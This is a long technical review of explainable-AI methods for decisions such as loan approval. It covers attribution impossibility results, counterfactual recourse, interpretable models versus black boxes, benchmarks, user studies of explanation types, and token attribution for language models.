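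A model with one feature shows how the proof works. Suppose a score depends only on income, and the background consists of the applicant, who earns €30,000, and one other person, who earns €80,000. If the applicant scores 50 and the other person scores 10, the mean is 30 and the applicant's attribution is +20. The attribution is the same whether the score rises or falls with income around €30,000. By changing the model far from the applicant, one can give the attribution any value without affecting the model's behaviour nearby. Linearity extends this to many features. One can therefore always construct two models with the same attribution, one rising near the applicant and the other falling, and any rule that uses only the attribution must give the same answer for both.

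This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for trained models than for the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for certain backgrounds. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all of the tests. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

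Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's survival results. The theorem implies that the Shapley values alone could not establish this, though the conclusion may still be true.

### Asking the model directly

The theorem does not apply to some what-if questions. Attributions describe a linear model correctly, and the gradient correctly answers questions about sufficiently small changes to the input of any smooth model. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even for tiny changes, because they also depend on the model's behaviour at distant background points. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proposes a framework that keeps linearity but drops completeness. The theorem does not cover such methods, but that alone does not make them reliable.

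The simplest alternative is to run the model on the changed inputs. Suppose a user wants to detect whether the output changes by at least ε when a feature moves within a range of width δ, and the output never changes faster than L per unit. Then n random queries detect the change with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features.

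*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) uses direct queries to score each feature by the share of feasible changes to that feature alone that would produce the desired decision. This is the necessity measure of Mothilal and colleagues, restricted to changes a person could make. In the 2024 paper's example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused credit. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because nobody can change it.

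They also give the example of a refused applicant from a real credit dataset. The applicant could not change some of the four features with the largest SHAP values, and changing the others would not have helped. Responsiveness scores identified the only two features that could change the decision, monthly income and having several credit lines.

In the loan model, A gets an importance score of 1 for history and 0 for the other features. C gets 0 for every feature, which could mean either that approval is impossible or that C has to change several features together. Cheon and colleagues recommend checking which is true before sending an explanation. For C, the contrastive explanation is {income, history}, so changing both together can get C approved.

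The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to counterfactuals, because they come from running the model on the changed input, but each one shows the model's output only at that input. Günther and colleagues, who found both counterfactuals and SHAP uninformative about complex models, suggest that developers also vouch that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input. The guaranteed counterfactuals of Ignatiev and colleagues offer a similar assurance.

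### Advice that changes smoothly

Another impossibility result affects attributions and counterfactuals alike. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider two reasonable requirements:

- Recourse sensitivity: whenever a person can reach a good enough outcome by moving a limited distance, the attribution points in a direction that leads to one.
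- Continuity: a small change in the person's features never causes a jump in the attribution.

They prove, under three mild assumptions, that for some continuous models no attribution method can meet both requirements. The person's satisfaction must depend only on the model's outputs before and after the change, some change of output must satisfy a person who is not already satisfied, and there must be room to move further than the distance limit.

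One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out from the background. Let x be how much brighter the person is than the background. Suppose the website accepts pictures with x² ≥ 9, and the user can change x by up to 4. If a rejected picture has x below −1, the user can only succeed by lowering x, so the attribution must be negative. If x is above 1, the user has to raise it, so the attribution must be positive. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere between −1 and 1, which gives the user no direction even though either raising or lowering x would work there.

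Methods differ in which requirement they give up. SmoothGrad is always continuous, so it sometimes fails to point to an available change. Counterfactuals always point to an available change if one exists, but they sometimes change abruptly between similar inputs. For example, the closest accepted picture is at −3 for x = −0.1 and at 3 for x = 0.1, so two almost identical pictures get opposite advice. Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse before continuity when the purpose is advice. That seems right, since continuous advice is no use if following it does not work.

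Some models allow both. If the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the closest accepted input is unique and moves smoothly with the person's features. Every linear classifier meets this condition. The loan model also meets it, even though income and history interact, if those two features can take values between 0 and 1 and the missed payment stays fixed. The website doesn't meet it, because its accepted pictures form two separate groups.

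For other models, the explanation can list every direction that works instead of choosing one. Users with x between −1 and 1 would all learn that they can make the person either brighter or darker than the background. Just above 1, one option would disappear but the other would still work, so a tiny difference between pictures would not reverse anyone's advice.

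## Whether explanations should be added afterwards or built into the model

Attributions and counterfactuals usually start from a finished model that may be too complicated to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions about matters such as bail or medical treatment, developers should train a readable model in the first place. The argument runs as follows:

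1. If an explanation always matched the black box, people could use the explanation and discard the black box.
2. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a reader can't tell which cases those are.
3. An explanation that agrees with the model may still use different features, or omit too much to be useful. In one example, the highlighted regions of a photograph looked almost the same whether they were meant to explain the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".
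4. On tables of meaningful features, readable models are often as accurate as complex ones, so a black box has no advantage to set against these faults.

Rudin supports the claim about accuracy with several cases. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, but interpreting the results and correcting the data brought significant improvements. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18–20, for people aged 21–23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS needs over 130 entries per person. If each entry had a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error.

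Rudin also expects such cases because a limited dataset usually allows many models that are about equally accurate, and a large, varied set of models probably includes a readable one. This conjecture is plausible, but finding the readable model can be a hard computational problem.

The claim that explanations must sometimes be wrong applies only to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. "A long history would have brought approval" is exactly true of applicant A, even though it could not replace the loan model. Rudin partly accepts this and suggests calling many such results "trends" or "summary statistics" instead of explanations.

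Even an exact counterfactual is, on its own, little help to a judge who has to combine the score with something that is not in the data. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, for example, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

### Surrogates that agree for the wrong reason

Rudin's objections are strongest against surrogates, which are simple models trained to predict a black box's outputs. LIME fits a surrogate near a single case, while a global surrogate covers the whole population. To make a global surrogate, an analyst runs the black box on many cases and trains a simple model, such as a short decision tree, on the results.

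For decisions, the usual measure of fit is the share of cases in which the two models agree. For scores, Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, use the uninterpreted variation ratio:

U = E[(F(X) − g(X))²] / E[(F(X) − E[F(X)])²]

where g is the surrogate. A perfect copy has a ratio of 0, and a surrogate that always predicts the mean has a ratio of 1.

Suppose an analyst imitates the loan model using only its constant and main effects. Every score is then off by 10 points, so U is 100/825, or 0.12. The surrogate gets seven of the eight decisions right. It gets the other wrong by giving 50 points to the applicant with a high income, a short history and no missed payment, whom the lender refused with a score of 40.

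A surrogate can also agree with a model by using features the model doesn't use. Suppose a lender's program approves 250 of 1,000 applicants. The program never receives an address, but 225 of the approved applicants and only 75 of the refused ones live in the north of the city. A surrogate that approves everyone in the north and refuses everyone else would agree with the program on 900 of the 1,000 applicants.

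| Surrogate rule | Approvals matched | Refusals matched | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve anyone from the north | 225 of 250 | 675 of 750 | 90% |
| Approve anyone with a high income | 250 of 250 | 500 of 750 | 75% |

The rule based on address fits better, even though the lender uses income rather than addresses. A refused applicant who read that rule might move house without improving their chances of approval.

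Rudin believes that something similar happened with COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If that is correct, COMPAS could still treat one group worse than another, but the linear model would be the wrong evidence for how it does so.

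Restricting a surrogate to the model's own inputs would rule out the address, but the surrogate could still use the wrong one of those inputs. In the loan variant where income and history always go together, a surrogate that uses only history can match every decision of a lender that uses only income. The analyst can distinguish them only by running both on altered cases. Companies can also manipulate post hoc explanations to mislead an auditor.

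### Replies to Rudin

Some tasks may need a complex model. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that readable models cannot adequately handle many real problems. It cites Watson and colleagues, who say doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns tabular data. For images, Rudin points to prototype networks such as ProtoPNet, but these still measure similarity in a way people cannot interpret.

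A partial description can also be enough for its purpose. In debugging, for example, an explanation only has to point to something a developer can check. Rudin mentions a network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which identified the equipment and had nothing to do with the patient's illness. She writes that either a readable model or a post hoc explanation would have revealed the problem.

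A readable structure also does not guarantee that people understand the model. *No silver bullet*, a direct reply to this line of argument, argues that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model and that such models need explaining too. Suppose a decision tree for the loan checks missed payments first, then income, then history. A's path is "missed payment, high income, short history, refuse". The path is accurate, but A could easily think that all three facts mattered, when the short history alone guarantees refusal.

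Molnar and colleagues note that a model can also become hard to interpret because of its size, as with a linear model with hundreds of features or a deep decision tree. Rudin says the definition of interpretability depends on the field, but often favours models with few parts because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

### Explainable boosting machines

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, tries to stay readable without being as simple as a short list of rules. It is an additive model with some pairwise terms:

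F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The second sum covers only a selected set of pairs. Training adds up many small decision trees, each using at most two features. The trees for each feature combine into one curve, and the trees for each pair combine into one heat map. For yes-or-no outcomes, the terms add up to the log-odds, which the model converts into a probability.

Asashiba and colleagues fit a similar decomposition to a black-box model that is already trained, so it can leave some of the variation in that model's predictions unexplained. An EBM's curves and heat maps are the model itself, so they leave nothing unexplained. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) therefore describes its explanations of individual predictions as exact.

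The loan model already has this form, but it can be split into terms in more than one way. For example, the lender's 40-point bonus becomes an interaction of ±10 in the functional ANOVA. Even when an explanation is exact, a reader has to know which convention the software follows.

Bordt and von Luxburg show that built-in and post hoc explanations are nearly the same for such models. If a model has no interactions, its SHAP values with marginal removal exactly equal the heights of its centred curves, even when the features are correlated. If it has pairwise terms, n-Shapley values for n = 2 match its curves and pairwise terms in the same way, as they did for the loan model. Bordt and von Luxburg checked the case without interactions using the standard Kernel SHAP software, and the estimates lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

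With conditional removal, the result holds only when the features are independent. The lender's formula 20 + 70I − 20D is additive, yet conditional removal gave C's history a value of −17.5. The result also fits Rudin's first premise, since a short post hoc explanation can reproduce the whole model only when the model is already simple enough to read.

Post hoc estimates of feature importance can be poor even when the model itself provides the exact answer. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained an EBM to identify people who had had a heart attack, then compared its own importance ranking with post hoc rankings of the same model. On a scale where 1 means identical order, Kernel SHAP scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed at about 0.63, and only about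 six of its top ten features were in the EBM's top ten. Part of the gap may arise because an EBM lists interactions separately, while SHAP divides them among the features.

Exact terms can also be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that EBM heat maps are often so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike instead restricts each pairwise term to a smooth, lopsided hill. On six datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as additive models with unrestricted pairwise terms.

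### Accuracy on tabular data

Rudin's claim about accuracy is easier to test now than in 2018. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a continuously updated benchmark of 51 datasets, hand-picked from 1,053. It ranks methods by Elo, a rating based on pairwise wins. A method with a 400-point lead should win about ten times for every loss. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points.

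The benchmark also reports improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's, averaged over datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes a leaderboard of 99 entries, dated 31 October 2026.

| Method | Elo, all datasets | Elo, 38 classification datasets | Elo, 13 regression datasets | Improvability, all datasets |
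|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 17.1% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 33.8% |

The last three rows combine several tuned versions of each method. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read, has an overall rating of 1,220.

By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets. The difference in improvability is small, though, so Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against boosted trees, at least for classification. It holds up much less well against tabular foundation models, which are networks that developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables, most of them synthetic. For a new task, the network takes the labelled cases as input and makes predictions without further training. One of them, Kumo-Tabular, should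 beat the EBM on about 98% of datasets. Tabular foundation models are also very opaque, and *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that researchers still understand very little about how these models compute predictions.

TabArena covers only tasks for which a random split between training and test data is appropriate, whereas a lender has to predict how future applicants will behave. Cheng and colleagues also report results for BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes splits by time and by group. Kumo-Tabular leads LightGBM by 263 points on BeyondArena's classification datasets, about half of its lead in TabArena. The BeyondArena results do not include an EBM.

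Performance also differs widely between tasks, which averages don't show. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares the foundation model TabPFN-3 with XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, on medical data. TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 against XGBoost's 0.828 on a diabetes dataset, a difference well within the reported variation. The difference was clearer on two intensive-care datasets, where TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 against 0.819 and 0.759 against 0.792.

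In the heart-attack study, choosing a readable model barely reduced accuracy. Bin Tareaf and colleagues used survey answers from 442,067 Americans and measured accuracy by AUC. After they removed two features that could reveal an existing diagnosis, the EBM scored 0.8430, the boosted trees of CatBoost 0.8439 and the foundation model TabICL 0.8440. Even logistic regression reached 0.8405. Removing the two features lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst models. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took 19 minutes.

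Editing the EBM also made its detection rates more equal for men and women. With a single threshold, the rate was on average 12.8 percentage points lower for women. Bin Tareaf and colleagues reduced the gap to 1.0 point by removing the terms that involved sex and adjusting the baseline for each group. Separate thresholds for men and women reduced XGBoost's gap about as much, so fixing the problem did not require a readable model, but the edits to the EBM leave a record that an auditor can inspect.

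Some developers now build explanations into foundation models. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace the last layer so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes. Their model performed about as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. Users can see how much each past case contributed to a prediction, but the weights come from an opaque network, much as in ProtoPNet. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) trains a model to produce Shapley values along with its predictions. Users can follow only part of the calculation in both designs, as in a concept bottleneck model.

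### Evidence for a particular task

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems more practical, because a company could satisfy the stronger one by not searching thoroughly for an interpretable model.

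The heart-attack study is a good template for such a report. Bin Tareaf and colleagues decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.005 in AUC would not matter, gave every model the same features, and then tested the unchanged models on the following year's survey. The EBM scored 0.8395 and TabICL 0.8411, a difference within that margin. A lender could do the same with past and later applicants. If a well-tuned readable model came within the margin, the lender would have no reason to prefer a black box for its accuracy. The lender would also need to check that loan officers and applicants could use the readable model, since an EBM with dozens of irregular heat maps might be no clearer to them than boosted trees.

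If the black box outperformed the interpretable model by more than the margin, the lender should estimate how many more defaults it would avoid and how many more good borrowers it would approve, then compare those benefits with the harm from wrong explanations. The lender can measure some of that harm directly by making the changes each explanation recommends and counting how often the model still rejects the applicant.

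## Whether any type of explanation helps people more than the others

People make better decisions with an AI's answer and an explanation than without help, but most of the improvement seems to come from the answer. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles and compared the share of cases that participants classified correctly.

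| People with AI answers and explanations, compared with | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with AI answers only | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The effects are differences between group averages, measured in standard deviations. If participants' scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an AI answer with an explanation would raise average accuracy by about 5 points, and only about 1 of those points would come from the explanation.

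Researchers can't separate the benefit of an explanation from the benefit of the AI's answer unless some participants see the answer alone. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) compared people who had no AI help, people who saw only the AI's answers, and people who also saw explanations. The answers tended to make people more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations added anything meaningful. The AI's accuracy was the best predictor of people's accuracy. Many studies lack an answer-only group, and Haag had to exclude 82 articles because they had neither that group nor one without AI help.

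The true benefit may be smaller than 0.09. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which covers weaknesses such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. Compared with AI answers alone, explanations had an effect of 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07, and its interval includes zero.

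Haag also compared three types of explanation, again using people who saw only the AI's answers as the control. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), made the same comparison with 14 papers.

| Type of explanation | Effect, 2024 | Effect, 2026 | 95% interval, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
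| Examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The differences between types were not statistically significant in either version (p = 0.49 in 2026). Feature attribution came last in 2024 and first in 2026, so these rankings are a poor basis for choosing a type. The types differed significantly when Haag compared each type with no support, but that comparison also reflects how good the AI was in each study.

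### Four measures of benefit

Accuracy is only one way to measure whether an explanation helps. Researchers use four main kinds of measure:

- Prediction: whether people can tell what the model will do with a new case.
- Decision accuracy: whether people reach the right answer about the case itself.
- Appropriate reliance: whether people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.
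- Opinion: whether people find an explanation satisfying, trust the model or consider it fair.

An explanation can make people's decisions more accurate without helping them understand the AI or notice its mistakes. Suppose a loan officer working alone judges 70% of borrowers correctly, and the AI judges 80% correctly. An explanation that persuades the officer to accept every answer would raise the officer's accuracy to 80%, even if the officer understood nothing about the AI. To score above 80%, the officer has to overrule the AI, and mostly when it is wrong.

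Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies had found gains from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best human-AI team. Explanations would produce this pattern if they mainly made people more willing to follow the AI. Such persuasion is a risk, since participants in the HIVE tests of prototypes accepted more than half of the wrong predictions.

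Predicting a model's output is a different skill from making good decisions. A loan officer who has memorised the lender's formula can predict its every decision but may not know who will repay. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that results from substitute tasks, such as predicting the AI's answer, did not predict the results of real decision tasks. People's opinions did not predict their performance either. This is a problem for anyone who picks the explanation users like best, or the one that matches their own intuition, as many of the practitioners surveyed by Krishna and colleagues did.

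### Loan decisions with four types of explanation

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, ran an experiment close to this report's running example. They divided 288 people into six groups and asked them to approve or refuse loan applications. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's answer, its confidence in that answer and its accuracy on test data. The other four groups saw the same information and one type of explanation:

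- three similar past applications
- a bar chart of SHAP values
- an if-then rule that nearly always led to the same answer
- three counterfactuals generated by DiCE

Participants practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided eight more without feedback. The AI was right about only five of the last eight, although the screen showed its test accuracy as 83%.

Cau and Spano expected the SHAP chart to produce the most accurate decisions, but the results did not support this. They set a strict significance threshold of 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses, and neither SHAP (p = 0.035) nor counterfactuals (p = 0.015) met it. Direct comparisons between the groups also found no significant differences. The estimates appear to be relative to the group without AI. If that group had been right half of the time, the estimates would imply an accuracy of about 58% with SHAP and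 60% with counterfactuals. The abstract's claim that counterfactuals improved accuracy is stronger than the main test supports.

An exploratory analysis by Cau and Spano gives a better reason to be interested in counterfactuals. Its coefficients suggest that counterfactuals mainly helped people overrule the AI's wrong answers, which a lender would want. Counterfactuals had an effect on accuracy of +0.87 (in log-odds), which changed by −0.84 when the AI was right, so almost no benefit remained in those cases. This reading assumes that the +0.87 refers to cases where the AI was wrong, as the labels suggest. Cau and Spano instead conclude that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct answers. Each person saw only three wrong answers, and the analysis was not one of the planned tests, so another study would need to confirm the result.

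The AI's displayed confidence had a much clearer effect. The odds that people agreed with the AI were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high. People found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP chart, but their decisions were at least as accurate with the counterfactuals.

### Knowledge of the subject

The same explanation may help with one subject and not with another. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared four types of explanation (feature importance, feature contributions to the prediction, nearest neighbours and counterfactuals) with a group that saw no explanation. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and in the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area. Everyone made 32 predictions, first alone and then again after seeing the model's answer, so the researchers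 could see when the model changed someone's mind.

Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it only when it was right. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. Two of the four types of explanation slightly improved how well people's trust matched the model's correctness when the subject was reoffending, but none did when it was forests. According to Cau and Spano, feature contributions came closest to providing all three benefits when people knew something about the subject.

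Prior knowledge is a plausible reason for the difference. Someone who sees that a model gives a lot of weight to a defendant's age can object only if they have some idea of how much age should matter. But the two tasks differ in other ways, such as the features involved and how strongly people feel about the outcome, so the experiments cannot show that knowledge was the cause.

### Counterfactual and causal explanations

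Haag excluded studies in which people predict what a model will do. Warren, Keane and Byrne used such predictions to compare counterfactual with causal explanations in *Features of Explainability* (2022). They asked 127 people to predict the output of an app that judged whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit. The app used a standard formula with five features: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender, and whether the driver had a full stomach.

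Participants first made predictions about 40 people and saw the app's decision after each one. They then made 40 more predictions without feedback. In the first part, the control group learned only the decision, for example that John was over the limit. The causal group also learned that this was because he drank 4 units, and the counterfactual group learned that he would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4.

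| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, by about two correct answers in 40. The causal group did not differ significantly from either. Satisfaction and trust were lowest in the causal group, even though it was at least as accurate as the control group. A developer who relied on these ratings might have concluded that causal explanations were worse than no explanation.

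The comparison favours counterfactuals in that only they added information, as Warren and colleagues acknowledge. A causal explanation pointed to a number already on the screen, whereas a counterfactual showed the app's decision for a second, slightly different person. The advantage may therefore come from the extra case, and a causal explanation with another example might work just as well.

Between the first and second parts, all three groups improved at predictions about gender and a full stomach, but not at those about units, weight or drinking time. Gender and a full stomach each had only two possible values, which may have made them easier to learn about. If so, the feature an explanation mentions could matter as much as the type of explanation.

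### Judgements of fairness and trust

For some purposes, a good explanation should lower people's opinion of a model. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained a simple model on the COMPAS data, with race as one of its features, and a second version on data they had processed to reduce racial bias. Each of 160 people saw six predictions from one of the versions and rated their fairness from 1 to 7. For two of the six cases, the researchers had looked for defendants whose prediction would change if only their race changed.

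Each participant saw one of four types of explanation. Two were global: the weight of each feature, and the reoffending rates of different groups in the training data. Two were local: the changes that would reverse the prediction, and the outcomes of similar cases.

People rated the race-dependent predictions as less fair, and the difference was larger with local explanations. This makes sense because a counterfactual such as "if Nolan had been Caucasian" clearly shows when a defendant is close enough to the boundary for race to decide the outcome, while a list of weights does not. About a third of participants considered it fair or neutral to use race, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the corrected one.

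The evidence is weaker that counterfactuals were the best type for exposing the original model's bias. The relevant statistical test was far from significant (p = 0.66) until Dodge and colleagues accounted for participants' prior views, which brought it to p = 0.03. They tried several versions of the statistical analysis before reaching that result, and each combination of explanation type and model version had only about 20 participants. The study also had no group without an explanation, so it can compare types but cannot show that any of them was better than no explanation.

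As with fairness, a higher trust rating is not always better. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, so differences in explainability would account for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The results varied a lot between studies, and Atf and Lewis did not compare types of explanation. Even a much stronger correlation would not show that explanations help, because people who trust a model more may also accept more of its mistakes.

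### From no average difference to no difference

The data are too imprecise to establish Haag's conclusion that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance in classification tasks. If we treat the 2026 estimates as independent, feature attributions could be better than counterfactuals by about 0.38 standard deviations or worse by about 0.12. An advantage of 0.38 would be four times the average benefit of adding an explanation.

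Individual studies are even less precise. With 48 people per group, as in the loan experiment, a simple comparison at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations. To detect a difference of 0.09 with the same reliability, researchers would need about 1,900 people per group.

The categories are also broad. Haag counts anchors as counterfactuals, although an anchor describes what can change *without* affecting the prediction. In formal logic terms, this groups sufficient reasons with contrastive explanations. Feature attribution includes both global importance scores and heat maps of images. Differences within a category could easily be as large as those between categories.

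An average can also hide opposite effects, as a flat partial dependence curve does when a feature helps some applicants and hurts others. There is some evidence that this didn't happen in these studies. Haag estimates that about 50% of the variation between results in the AI-only comparison was beyond what chance would produce, but this fell to 15% when five unusual results were removed. More variation should have remained if explanations helped greatly in some studies and did serious harm in others. However, removing extreme results reduces variation anyway, and participants did similar tasks in all of these studies.

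The main reason to think the type of explanation may matter is that the studies used similar tasks. Participants had to classify a case, such as by deciding whether a borrower will repay, and neither a counterfactual nor an attribution directly answers that question. Applicant A wants to know what to change. The counterfactual is the better guide to that, because A's Shapley values could suggest clearing the missed payment instead. A study that measures only classification accuracy cannot show this difference.

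Haag makes a related argument using cognitive fit theory, which holds that people solve problems better when the form of the information suits the task. This would explain why no type of explanation is best for every task. But Haag did not rate how well each explanation suited its task, so the meta-analysis does not test the theory. The fairness study comes closer to testing it, because its local explanations were better at revealing problems with individual cases.

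### A study of types and questions

A better test would give every type of explanation several different jobs. Researchers could use one loan model and the same applicants throughout, and compare feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar cases with the AI's answer alone. Participants would then answer questions such as these:

| Question | How to score the answer | Type that should do best if fit matters |
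|---|---|---|
| What could this applicant change to get approved? | Run the model on the changed application | Counterfactuals |
| Does the model use a feature that it shouldn't? | Check whether the person finds a fault that the researchers planted | Feature attributions |
| Is this applicant unlike most past applicants? | Compare the application with the training data | Similar cases |
| Will this applicant repay? | Check the real outcome, separately for right and wrong AI answers | No clear favourite |

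If explanations help more when they match the question being asked, each type should do best on the question it is designed to answer, even if all types have the same average score. If one type does best on every question, it is probably better in general. The type of explanation would seem unimportant only if the differences between types were close to zero on every question and the confidence intervals were narrow.

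Participants should answer some questions about the applicants in the explanations and others about new applicants. Someone who has read a counterfactual can copy the answer to the first question. That answer is useful to the applicant, but copying it does not show that the reader understands the model. Participants should also resemble the people who would use each explanation, such as applicants for the first question, auditors for the second and loan officers for the last. In the experiment by Cau and Spano, participants rated their experience with loan approval at an average of only 1.8 out of 5.

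To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two types on one question, the study would need about 390 people per group. Using separate participants for each of the 16 combinations would bring the total to about 6,300 people, not far below the 7,706 in Haag's entire comparison with AI answers alone. Researchers could reduce this to about 1,600 by asking everyone all four questions in random order, although practice on one question might affect the answers to the next.

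## How far the concepts carry over to large language models

The loan model has three features, and a high income means the same thing in every application. A large language model is a network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It may process thousands of tokens at once, and the meaning of each one depends on the others. Its output is text rather than a score, and unlike the loan model, it can be asked to explain its output.

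A method that scores tokens still needs a number to explain and a rule for removing a token. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) replaces the removed words with a mask token and measures the probability the model then assigns to its original answer. This is a common solution, but it counts the same answer in different words as a change.

Masking can also cause extrapolation, because many language models rarely see texts with gaps during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs. It learns by filling in masked tokens, so a masked prompt resembles its training data.

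### Interactions between tokens

Fumagalli and colleagues gave a model trained on film reviews the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The model scored it at 0.81 on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), compared with 0.54 for the baseline without the words. Although "but" lowered the score on its own, its Shapley value was positive because it had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable". This makes sense because readers give less weight to a complaint when "but" follows it. "Acting" also lowered the score on its own, which may be a bias the model learned from its training reviews.

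*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* extends this idea by giving interactions a direction. It treats one token's attribution as the payoff of a new game and computes how much each other token contributes to it. The effect of "but" on the attribution of "bad" can then differ from the effect of "bad" on the attribution of "but".

An exact calculation for these eight words takes 256 runs of the model. For 100 words it would take about 10³⁰, so methods for longer texts have to assume that most interactions are negligible. Kang and colleagues write the output for a set S of masked words as

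f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

where the sum runs over every possible group of words T, and F(T) is a coefficient for that group. The loan score has the same form if S is the set of features that equal 1. Five of its eight coefficients are non-zero, and they have the same sizes as the components of its functional ANOVA.

SPEX assumes sparsity, meaning that nearly all the coefficients are close to zero, and that each large coefficient involves only a few words. It chooses its masks so that each measurement adds many coefficients together. If few are large, most of these sums contain at most one large coefficient. Further masks then flip that coefficient's sign in a pattern that identifies its group of words, a technique borrowed from error-correcting codes. SPEX works for up to about 1,000 words or sentences. In one example with 128 sentences, it picked out the three that people had marked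 as necessary for answering the question.

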